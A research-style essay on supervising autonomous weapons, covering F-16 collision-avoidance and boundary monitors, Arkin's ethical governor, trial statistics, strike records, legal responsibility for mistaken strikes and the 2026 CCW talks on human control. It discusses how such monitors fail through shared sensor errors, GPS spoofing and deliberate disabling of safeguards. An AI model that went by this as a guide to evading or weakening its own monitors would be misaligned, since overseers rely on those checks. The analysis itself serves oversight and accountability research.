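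In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the F-16's automatic collision-avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was an expert and could see what was wrong, but he had no control over the student's aircraft.

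Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft between late 2014 and about 2019. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, but the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar, slightly older count. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into the ground and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths.

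Preventing collisions was only the designers' third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can interrupt the system or switch it off, and it must not activate during landing or refuelling. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers made the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds before escape would become impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off.

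More recent tests applied the idea to boundaries. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that gradually blends its own commands with the pilot's as an aircraft approaches a limit. In September 2024, a pilot in a modified F-16 deliberately tried to cross a boundary line on the map, fly below a minimum altitude and above a maximum, and exceed a g-force limit. The monitor passed all 14 test points. It kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and behind the line, but the g-force sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the engineers' model did. The monitor's mathematical guarantee depends on that model being accurate enough.

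A similar monitor could keep an armed drone inside its area and stop it from firing after its permission expired. It would need no radio link, add almost no delay, and work even if the main software were too complex for anyone to understand. But it would only limit where and when the drone could attack. It would not check whether a target was lawful.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to extend automatic monitoring to the laws of war. In 2009, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, proposed a module that checks each attack before the weapon carries it out. Its programmers write the law and the rules of engagement as logical statements. The module works in stages, which *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) summarises:

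1. The governor checks whether the proposed attack would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled.
2. If so, it vetoes the attack, notifies the planning software so that it can look for another plan, and warns the operator.
3. If not, it searches for the combination of weapon, aiming pattern and release point that is most likely to destroy the target with the least damage to its surroundings.

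A governor of this kind can easily enforce a rule such as "no strikes within 500 metres of this hospital", which requires only a map and a distance. Proportionality is much harder to check:

| | Will the aircraft hit the ground? | Would the harm to civilians be excessive? |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor needs | Position, speed and a terrain map | Who is nearby, what the weapon would do to them, and what destroying the target is worth |
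| How quickly this changes | The terrain hardly changes | People can arrive within seconds |
| How testers can tell whether the answer was right | They measure the height | They ask lawyers and commanders, who may disagree |
| What to do in doubt | Pull up | Usually hold fire, but this can cost lives if the weapon is defending people |

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) stated that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to assess proportionality. A language model can now produce a plausible argument about whether an attack would be excessive, and it may be right in most cases. But an army would have to show how often the model was wrong, and testers cannot count errors until people agree on the right answers. They could limit the test to clear cases, such as bombing a full school to kill one sentry, but they would learn little about the cases in which commanders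 need help.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) identifies another gap in governors, which judge only single actions or short plans. A swarm might make ten attacks that each just pass the test but together leave a neighbourhood without water. The paper proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable.

The governor also depends on the weapon's sensor data. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that the robot and its governor classify a situation correctly when fighters may not wear uniforms. If the camera software labels a bus a troop carrier, a governor that receives only that label will apply the rules for troop carriers and approve the attack.

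Giving the governor its own recognition software would help, but errors shared with the weapon would limit the benefit. Suppose the weapon and the governor each mistake one bus in 100 for a troop carrier. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about one bus in 10,000. If half of each system's errors came from a shared cause, such as fog in front of the same camera, both would be wrong about one bus in 200, which is 50 times as many. A thermal camera or radar would reduce the overlap but add weight and cause more false vetoes. Navigation has the same weakness. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS. If a boundary monitor relied on the same GPS receiver as the drone's autopilot, it would not detect false signals that gave both the wrong position.

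### How many tests are enough

Suppose a weapon fails in a share *p* of trials and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time. This gives a simple rule:

95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials

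To show that a weapon attacks fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A rate of one in 1,000 is still high for a large war, since drones that encountered 10,000 civilian vehicles would attack about ten of them. Even a weapon that fails only once in 10,000 trials on average has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000. After a single failure, testers need about 4,700 trials in all to support the same claim.

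The result applies only to the conditions tested. If testers spread 3,000 trials evenly over five kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather, each combination gets 200 trials, enough to show only that its failure rate is below 1.5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 for every combination would take 45,000 trials. Repeating nearly the same trial, such as flying past the same parked truck, adds little evidence.

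Enemies make the problem worse because they look for whatever fools the weapon. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive listed jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 2023 version calls for weapons to work "against adaptive adversaries". A statistical bound can't guarantee that, because it holds only if the war resembles the tests. Testers can hire a team to try to deceive the weapon, but the team may not anticipate what the enemy will do.

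By the same arithmetic, 14 successful test points rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent for the F-16 monitor. But engineers don't have to rely on trials alone when a monitor follows simple rules. They can prove mathematically that it will keep the aircraft within its limits, if their model of the aircraft is right, and then use flights to check the model. They can't write a similar proof for software that recognises trucks, because nobody can specify exactly what every truck looks like.

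Safeguards also need testing. To show that an abort command fails less than 1 per cent of the time, testers must send it about 300 times without a failure, including some times under jamming.

### Updates and retraining

Strictly speaking, the count of trials starts again whenever developers change the software. Retraining a recognition model on new pictures of tanks may make it worse at recognising tractors, and nobody can tell by reading the code. If an army can run 200 trials a day, 3,000 trials take 15 days. Developers who release a new version every two weeks to keep up with the enemy's camouflage would replace each version before testers had finished with it.

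Armies can speed this up by playing recorded sensor data through each new version, which may allow thousands of trials overnight. They should include every case that an earlier version got wrong. Replays test recognition in recorded situations, but they do not test how the whole weapon flies or interacts with others. Armies should also prevent weapons from learning during a mission, so that they attack with the same version they tested.

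Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not verify a separate monitor again when the main controller changes, because the monitor enforces the same limits whatever commands it receives. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) criticizes Arkin's governor because it cannot learn and depends on people to adjust it, but these traits are an advantage for testing.

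### What an investigator needs

After a wrong strike, an investigator has to find out whether the sensors, the software, the supervisor or the commander's plan was at fault. Alston wrote that any unmanned weapon, however automated, should make such investigations easier. A useful record would include:

- the software version, the limits the commander set, and who approved them;
- the raw images and sensor readings, as well as the labels the software gave them;
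- the other targets the software considered and how confident it was about each;
- what appeared on the supervisor's screen, when it appeared, and what the supervisor did;
- the weapon's position, the state of its radio link, and every intervention by a monitor.

The raw images matter because a log that contains only the word "tank" can't show that the object was a bulldozer. The times show how much supervision took place. If the Israeli military has a record of when each proposed target appeared on an officer's screen and when the officer approved it, publishing that record could settle the dispute over the 20 seconds.

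Some existing systems record much of this. The Vincennes's data tapes let investigators check the crew's testimony, and Auto GCAS has to record every activation. Cheap attack drones leave much less of a record because they usually destroy themselves. Investigators got their information about the Zaporizhzhia strike only because the memory of similar drones had survived and was unencrypted.

A drone with a communications link could send a final image and a summary of its decision just before impact. At 110 kilobytes, they would take about a second to send at one megabit per second. A drone without a link would have to store the record in memory that can survive the explosion, which adds weight and may give the enemy useful information. Encryption would protect that information, but it would also prevent the victims' own investigators from reading the record. The launching unit can at least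 keep a copy of the software and the limits the commander set.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a partial solution for interrupted links. Its design records each of the machine's verdicts against the officer who approved the plan, and runs some of the checks after the link returns. This may help identify who was responsible, but a check after the strike can't protect the people it hit. Arkin described a related idea to the technology writer Paul Hyman, in which a message would go to military lawyers for review after the action. He hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

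### When a safeguard is a weakness

Military planners can object that every delay and every radio link is a weakness an enemy can exploit. *Humanitarian Algorithms* similarly criticises Arkin's governor as a bottleneck that could block many legitimate attacks and make a weapon useless. The objection clearly holds for missile defence, where a ship may be sunk while it waits for a reply. It also holds where radio signals would reveal a crew's position, or where the enemy can jam the link at will.

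Jamming can have serious consequences. Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them wrong, and the link works for 600 of them. When the link works, the supervisor catches half the errors.

| Rule | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Correct attacks lost to jamming |
|---|---|---|
| No attack without approval | 6 | 392 |
| Attack unless someone aborts it | 14 | 0 |

Requiring approval prevents eight wrong attacks but also 392 correct ones, or 49 for each error avoided. An army fighting tanks on an empty plain would probably choose not to require approval at that ratio, but the law may oblige it to in a town, where each wrong attack might hit a bus.

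The objection does not apply to most of the other safeguards. Clocks, boundaries, firing codes, self-neutralisation and recorders need no radio link and add little or no delay. Even with an abort command, the drone only has to receive a signal, so it does not reveal itself by transmitting, though the sender may. An army that leaves out all safeguards because some are slow therefore gives up protection that would have hindered it very little.

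Armies may also remove safeguards that get in their way. Alston asked what would prevent people from circumventing human control, or insurgents from hacking a weapon. The 2023 directive requires hardware and software to be protected against tampering and cyberattack, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That may keep outsiders from disabling a boundary, but the army that owns the weapon can still order its engineers to disable it.

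### Alston's three measures in 2026

Alston wanted robotic weapons to be at least as safe as comparable manned ones, and engineering standards now cover part of this. The 2023 directive refers to the US military's general standard for system safety, and the standards body ASTM has published recommendations for certifying run-time assurance in aircraft. These help engineers prevent crashes and accidental firing. But comparing a drone's targeting with a soldier's would require knowing how often soldiers attack the wrong target in similar conditions, and armies seldom know this.

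His demand for testing before deployment is now US policy, but "sufficient confidence" could mean 300 clean trials or 3,000. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may since have changed. The memorandum also provides for an annual review, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hasty update could weaken testing and cause friendly-fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that adversaries might trigger such incidents to turn host countries against US bases. The memorandum's stated aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" gives some grounds for his concern, although a quicker procedure could still require enough trials.

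Recording has made less progress. A defence bill before Congress in June 2026 would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law, making them harder for a later administration to drop. But the Pentagon may have little evidence to include in an incident report if the drone involved kept no record.

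## Who is responsible when supervision fails?

The state that used the weapon is nearly always responsible for an unlawful strike, but it may be impossible to convict anyone of a war crime. War crimes usually require intent and knowledge, and a supervisor who was overloaded or trusted the machine too much probably had neither. Whoever assigned that supervisor too many weapons to oversee may deserve more blame, but that person is criminally liable under international law only in limited circumstances.

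In 2010, Alston wrote that it is generally easy to establish who is responsible when a person steers a robot by remote control and decides when to fire. As automation increases, he wrote, responsibility could lie with the programmer, the officials who approved the program, the commander, or a soldier who could have exercised oversight but chose not to. He asked how much supervision a person must exercise over a robot to be responsible for its actions, and whether it might sometimes be right to hold nobody accountable for an unlawful killing.

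Suppose an army sends twenty armed drones to attack military trucks in an enemy town, and one supervisor can veto their strikes. One drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The bus appears on the supervisor's screen for six seconds as an icon labelled "troop carrier". The supervisor is checking another drone's target and does nothing, and the drone kills twelve passengers. In an earlier test, supervisors of twenty drones had missed half of the wrong targets, and the commander had received the results.

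### The state

SIPRI (2022) considers it undisputed that people must remain responsible for autonomous weapons, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. The text under negotiation at the UN contains the same principle, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026).

A claim against the state must show that the strike was an act of the state and that it broke one of the state's obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. Under Article 4 of those rules, whatever a state's organs do counts as an act of the state, and the armed forces are one of those organs. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

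Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that a state is therefore responsible for every attack its forces launch, even if the weapon malfunctions. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin had objected that if no operator can intervene, the link between human conduct and the strike is too weak. Gaeta replies that, under the rules, responsibility depends on whether people were acting for the state, not on whether they caused the violation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) also relies on Article 4. Even Boutin would hold the state responsible in the bus case, because officials authorised the swarm and a supervisor could override it.

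Proving that the strike broke the law is harder. Gaeta thinks an honest and reasonable mistake does not excuse an attack on civilians, but other lawyers think the rules implicitly allow such mistakes. The test results would make it hard for the state to call this mistake reasonable, but the army holds those results and may never publish them.

The passengers' families may also have nowhere to bring their claim. States are generally immune from suits in one another's courts over what their armies do in war, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, the airliner that the Vincennes shot down in 1988. In 1996 the United States settled and paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

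### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The prosecutor must prove that the accused directed an attack, that civilians were its target, and that the accused intended them to be.

Gaeta argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon performs the act of attacking, regardless of how the weapon picks its target. This covers whoever launched the drones, but the supervisor only failed to stop one. Marta Bo, whose research is the subject of the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, asks whether such a failure can itself be a war crime. One obstacle, according to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), is that the law seems to treat a failure to act as committing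 a crime only when the crime is defined by its result. The Rome Statute defines this crime by conduct, whereas the parallel crime in Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury. If the swarm had needed the supervisor's approval and the supervisor had given it, the act would be much easier to prove. Switching from approval to a veto may therefore make supervisors harder to prosecute as well as less effective.

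Even if failing to stop the drone counts as an attack, the supervisor did not know the target was a bus. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, explains that such a mistake will usually rule out the intent and knowledge the ICC requires, even if the supervisor made it by trusting the machine too much. A supervisor who never checks is therefore harder to convict than one who looks at the picture, sees the bus and does nothing. Coco mentions a proposal, which no ICC judgment has adopted, to treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge. This would cover someone who suspected the truth and avoided confirming it.

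Launching an attack that will cause clearly excessive civilian harm is a separate war crime. The prosecutor must show that the accused actually judged the harm to be excessive, and a supervisor who never noticed the civilians made no such judgement. Knowledge may be easier to prove when the accused expected civilian deaths. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) cites press reports that Israel used an AI audio tool in late 2023 to estimate the location of the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. Officers reportedly approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. Scharf and Bazzy think that relying on the tool complicates accountability. But if the reports are right, the officers knew roughly what the strike would do, so the main legal question is whether they judged the harm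 excessive, regardless of which tool found the target.

Other laws set a lower standard. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I includes recklessness, which means foreseeing a possible result and accepting it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed that definition. A state can also make negligence a crime in its own law, which would cover someone who missed a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The table assumes that failing to stop an attack counts as the criminal act.

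| What the supervisor knew | Intent and knowledge (ICC) | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw that the target was a bus full of civilians and let the attack proceed | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Thought it might be a bus and accepted the risk | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Had time to check but trusted the icon without thinking | Not guilty | Not guilty | Possibly guilty |
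| Was checking another drone's target, as ordered | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo found that even the lower standards would not be met in most cases where people and machines select targets together, because the machine changes what people perceive and foresee.

### Command responsibility

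Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes others commit. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists three things a prosecutor must prove: the commander was the perpetrator's superior, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so some lawyers want to apply it to machines.

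Scharf and Bazzy, writing mainly about target-recommendation software, propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to monitor a system and ensure that it had been properly designed and tested, much as they must train soldiers. Since nobody can discipline software, investigators would look for the people at fault. Scharf and Bazzy would extend responsibility to developers and procurement officers because they think these people also exercise a form of command.

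*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) rejects the reading that treats a weapon as a subordinate. A superior must have effective control, which includes the ability to punish subordinates or refer them for prosecution, and nobody can do either to a drone. The subordinate must also have committed a crime, which requires a state of mind that a machine does not have. Supporters of the reading reply that a forbidden act is enough, even if whoever performed it was not culpable. Coco notes that no court has accepted this.

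Spadaro's account of the present law is better. The alternative would mean convicting a commander of failing to prevent a war crime that, legally, nobody committed. It would also stretch "should have known about the crime" a long way, to "should have known that the software might fail". *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* accepts that the wording of Article 28 allows such an argument but finds that the leading precedent, the Yugoslavia tribunal's Blaškić case, goes against it.

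The supervisor is human and can therefore be a subordinate. But if the supervisor committed no crime because they did not know about the bus, Article 28 does not make the commander responsible. An army that overloads its supervisors can therefore make its commanders harder to convict under that article.

The strike does put everyone on notice. Spadaro writes that after a first malfunction, a superior may have to stand the system down until engineers have fixed it. Gaeta adds that someone who attacks again with a weapon that has already hit the wrong targets might be found to have intended the next wrong strike. That could make the commander guilty directly rather than under Article 28, but according to Spadaro, the ICC's appeals judges require virtual certainty about future events. If each mission has a one in five chance of a wrong strike, the chance of at least one wrong strike over 20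 missions is about 99 per cent, yet the commander is not virtually certain about any single mission. A prosecutor would probably have to prove knowledge about a particular attack, so a commander who runs a campaign that is almost sure to kill civilians by mistake might not meet the test.

### Claims against makers

Programmers are hard to prosecute for war crimes because they usually work in peacetime, without a link to any particular armed conflict. Gaeta suggests that the duty to review new weapons might become a personal duty for their developers, so that a serious failure could be a crime, but this idea is untested.

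The families could try to sue the manufacturer instead. They would normally have to show that a defect in the software caused the deaths. In the United States, they would also face two forms of immunity, according to Human Rights Watch. The first protects a contractor from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A manufacturer that hid tests showing that the software confused buses with troop carriers would lose this protection. It could still rely on the second, a rule that contractors owe no duty of care to people against whom the military directs force. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued companies involved in making Aegis, and a US appeals court dismissed their claims in 1992.

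Removing these immunities would help victims, but Human Rights Watch warns that commanders might then use autonomous weapons more readily in dangerous situations, expecting the makers to take the blame. Makers also have no control over where an army sends a weapon or how many people supervise it.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, because neither their makers nor their users can fully predict what they will do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. The programmer is a poor candidate, because a machine that makes its own choices will do things the programmer did not foresee, and the programmer may have warned the army about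 the risk. The commander is also a poor candidate if their orders no longer determine what the machine attacks. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) reports the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller's objection that people make targeting mistakes too. These often go unpunished for the same reason, a lack of intent. In 2015 a US gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody for war crimes, saying that they had not intentionally attacked a hospital. This accountability gap exists without autonomous weapons, but they could greatly increase the number of deaths that nobody is prosecuted for.

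Schmitt and others reply to Sparrow that a person still decides to use the weapon. The commander who sent the swarm could not predict that it would hit this bus, but knew that one person could not supervise twenty drones and sent them anyway. Commanders can be blamed for taking an unreasonable risk even if they didn't know who would be harmed. A state can enforce the duty to take feasible precautions through its own military law, for instance by punishing dereliction of duty.

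This reply largely defeats Sparrow's argument when the commander knows that supervision will fail. It is weaker when a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody could reasonably have expected. It also relies heavily on armies to punish their own commanders, because the ICC generally cannot punish recklessness of this kind.

### The Uber test driver

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish warns of the opposite danger, that the nearest human will take the blame for a system they had little control over. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers rather than the human.

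In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had programmed that software to wait a second before reacting to an emergency. Vasquez had been looking down until about a second before the impact, and an alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before it.

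The board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers inadequately and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had gone from two test drivers per car to one a few months before the crash.

In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum.

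The outcome partly fits Elish's argument, because the company's decisions left one bored person as the last safeguard, but only that person was convicted. However, the board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez supervised one car, had a clear view of the road, and could brake at any moment. The drone supervisor had to watch twenty machines, had an icon to judge from and six seconds to act, and was distracted by the work of supervising.

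The legal comparison is limited too. Arizona can prosecute a driver for negligence, whereas the ICC generally requires intent and knowledge. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much of the blame belonged to Uber. Uber also did not intend its car to hit anyone, while an army sends armed drones to destroy things and may lawfully kill some civilians in doing so. The case shows that a court can punish a human supervisor for a machine's failure, but it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a supervisor in war.

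### Liability without fault

In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that if nobody intended a violation or acted recklessly, no individual can be held directly liable for it. To close this gap, she proposes that states owe compensation for serious violations of international humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove fault. Space law provides a precedent. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is liable for the damage it causes on the ground, even if the state took every care.

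The bus passengers' families would then have to show only whose drone it was and that the strike violated the law, though they might still need the army's records to do so. They would not need to explain how the software worked or what the supervisor was thinking. The army would also have a financial reason to supervise its drones properly. The United States paid $300,000 for each wage earner killed on Flight 655. At that rate, twelve deaths would cost $3.6 million, enough to employ several more supervisors for years.

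A rich state might treat the compensation Crootof proposes as a cost of war, and compensation does not carry the same blame as a conviction. States would also have to agree to the scheme and to a body that could hear claims. The scheme would work best alongside punishment for reckless commanders, because compensation paid by the state might not deter them.

### When it is fair to blame the supervisor

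A supervisor can fairly be blamed for a particular strike only if they had enough knowledge, time and authority to prevent it, so even one who never looks away from the screen may be blameless. A commander who launches a drone is responsible for launching it even if nobody watches it.

The supervisor needs a recent picture of the target and some indication of why the software chose it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) holds that responsible commanders must understand the purpose, capabilities and limitations of their weapons. A supervisor should also know which mistakes the weapon tends to make, and should have practised catching them. Someone who sees only the label "troop carrier", and doesn't know that the software confuses buses with troop carriers, has no particular reason to object.

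It is fair to blame an operator only if they had more time to decide than trained people need under realistic conditions, after subtracting radio delay and time spent on other drones. If trained people need 15 seconds to check a target in realistic tests, it is unfair to blame an operator who had six.

Supervisors have authority only if their stop command works and they are allowed to use it on suspicion, without proving that the machine is wrong. They must also be able to pause the mission or refuse to take on more drones. A junior soldier who expects to be punished for stopping too many attacks has little real authority, even with the power to veto them.

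Whoever withheld any of these should take the blame for the resulting failures. Supervisors remain at fault if they waste the time they have, as Vasquez did by looking at her phone. The supervisor of the twenty drones did not waste time, but had neither a proper picture of the bus nor time to check it. The commander, who had the test results and could have sent fewer drones, deserves most of the blame, even if no international court could convict.

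## What human control have states agreed to require?

States have agreed that people must exercise control and judgement over autonomous weapons, but not that anyone must be able to watch or stop a particular attack. An expert group reached this non-binding agreement in September 2026. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave the group two more years to turn its text into an instrument, without deciding whether that instrument will be a treaty.

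The Group of Governmental Experts is open to every party, so most of its members are diplomats and government lawyers. Its task, according to United Nations (2025), was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States would therefore draft the contents first and debate their legal force later. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript that it met formally for 30 days over three years. He collected proposals in a "rolling text" that he kept revising. Because the group needed consensus, any of the 128 parties could block the result.

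### The December 2025 text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. Belgium later recalled that this phrase was already a compromise for the many states that had wanted "meaningful human control". The text lists five measures that states "should" take, among others:

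- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
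- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Because of the "and/or" in the fourth measure, a drone with no antenna would satisfy it if a timer destroyed the drone after an hour, even though nobody could stop the drone during that hour. The second measure covers most of what a commander can set before launch. None of the five measures gives a supervisor a minimum time to decide or limits how many weapons one person may watch. Elsewhere in the text, states are asked to reduce automation bias and provide understandable displays, but there is no standard for either.

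The text is firmer about what it prohibits. States may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires, and this would apply regardless of how many supervisors the weapon had.

### What changed by September

During the group's last week, states debated the chair's proposal to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the debate. Israel welcomed the change because the old wording might suggest that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Pakistan objected that calling only the judgment human might lead readers to conclude that a machine could do the controlling. Norway was also very sceptical,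 but would accept the new wording if the rest of the package made the human role clear.

The new order prevailed. The table compares the December text with what is known of the later drafts and the adopted report.

| Subject | December 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Number of attacks | Among the suggested limits | Dropped from the chair's draft in the last week; Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross asked for it back |
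| Switching the weapon off | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction or similar | Timely deactivation or neutralisation still in the draft in the last week; the United States and China wanted looser wording |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change without human intervention | A human must still authorise major changes |
| Predictability and explainability | Missing | Restored in the July draft, removed from the adopted report |
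| Design and development | Covered | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Covered | Removed |

Human Rights Watch reported these removals and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. It adds that the report now refers only to IHL, not to all international law. The chair described the scope slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway thinks this could include human rights law where it applies in war. Both descriptions are limited to armed conflict, so the text offers little protection to someone facing an automated gun at a peacetime border.

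Two of the removals bear directly on supervision. One was explainability, the only requirement aimed at Heyns's concern that supervisors cannot see why a machine chose its target. The chair was still trying to save it on 3 September. According to another United Nations transcript, he told delegates that some of them did not accept such terms as part of international humanitarian law, so he had added an explanation of what the terms meant. The adopted report still left them out.

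The removal of design and development from the text matters because engineers decide long before an attack whether a weapon will have a radio link, an abort command or a useful display. The December text asked states not to manufacture or acquire autonomous weapons that could not comply with international humanitarian law. The chair deleted that paragraph in the last week because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

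The group adopted the report by consensus, officially on 4 September, although the chair had stopped the clock that evening and delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted the report to serve as the basis for a treaty.

### Would a weapon too fast to supervise pass?

A ship's gun that gives its crew five seconds to intervene would almost certainly meet the requirement for human control, because the crew can anticipate what the gun will do, clear the area beforehand, and switch it off between attacks. States disagreed, however, over Ireland's proposal that people must remain able to act on their judgement for as long as a weapon is operating.

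Singapore replied that when air defences face threats arriving within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully, so Ireland's wording seemed to require something impossible. Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which its human operator can no longer stop the attack, though the weapon's own software might still abort it. Norway read Ireland's wording less strictly, as requiring that people be able to act on a judgement only when the law requires them to make one. It said the law does not require a crew to reconsider every second.

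On Norway's reading, even the Irish proposal would allow the naval gun. A drone that searches a town for two hours would probably breach the duty of constant care, which requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change, because nobody could act on the reassessment.

Pakistan explained the disagreement best by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to do something. An officer who studies the map, sets a time limit and launches a drone without a radio link may have taken great care, but has no capacity to stop the drone if a school bus appears. Pakistan feared that a state could make one conscientious assessment in advance and consider its duty met, whatever the weapon did next.

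The United States came close to accepting that result. It told the group that IHL always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the attack's expected effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians. It proposed adding measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, or to monitor the weapon and intervene, but only "to the extent feasible". The Red Cross wanted every listed measure to be a minimum requirement. But it too accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, as long as people control the weapon's effects in the specific attack.

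The swarm of twenty drones under one overloaded supervisor is harder to judge. The text does not limit the number of drones or the number of decisions per minute. The prohibition would apply if the commander could not anticipate and limit what the swarm would do, but the commander might reply that the area and duration were limited. A state that wanted to permit such a mission could interpret the text as allowing it.

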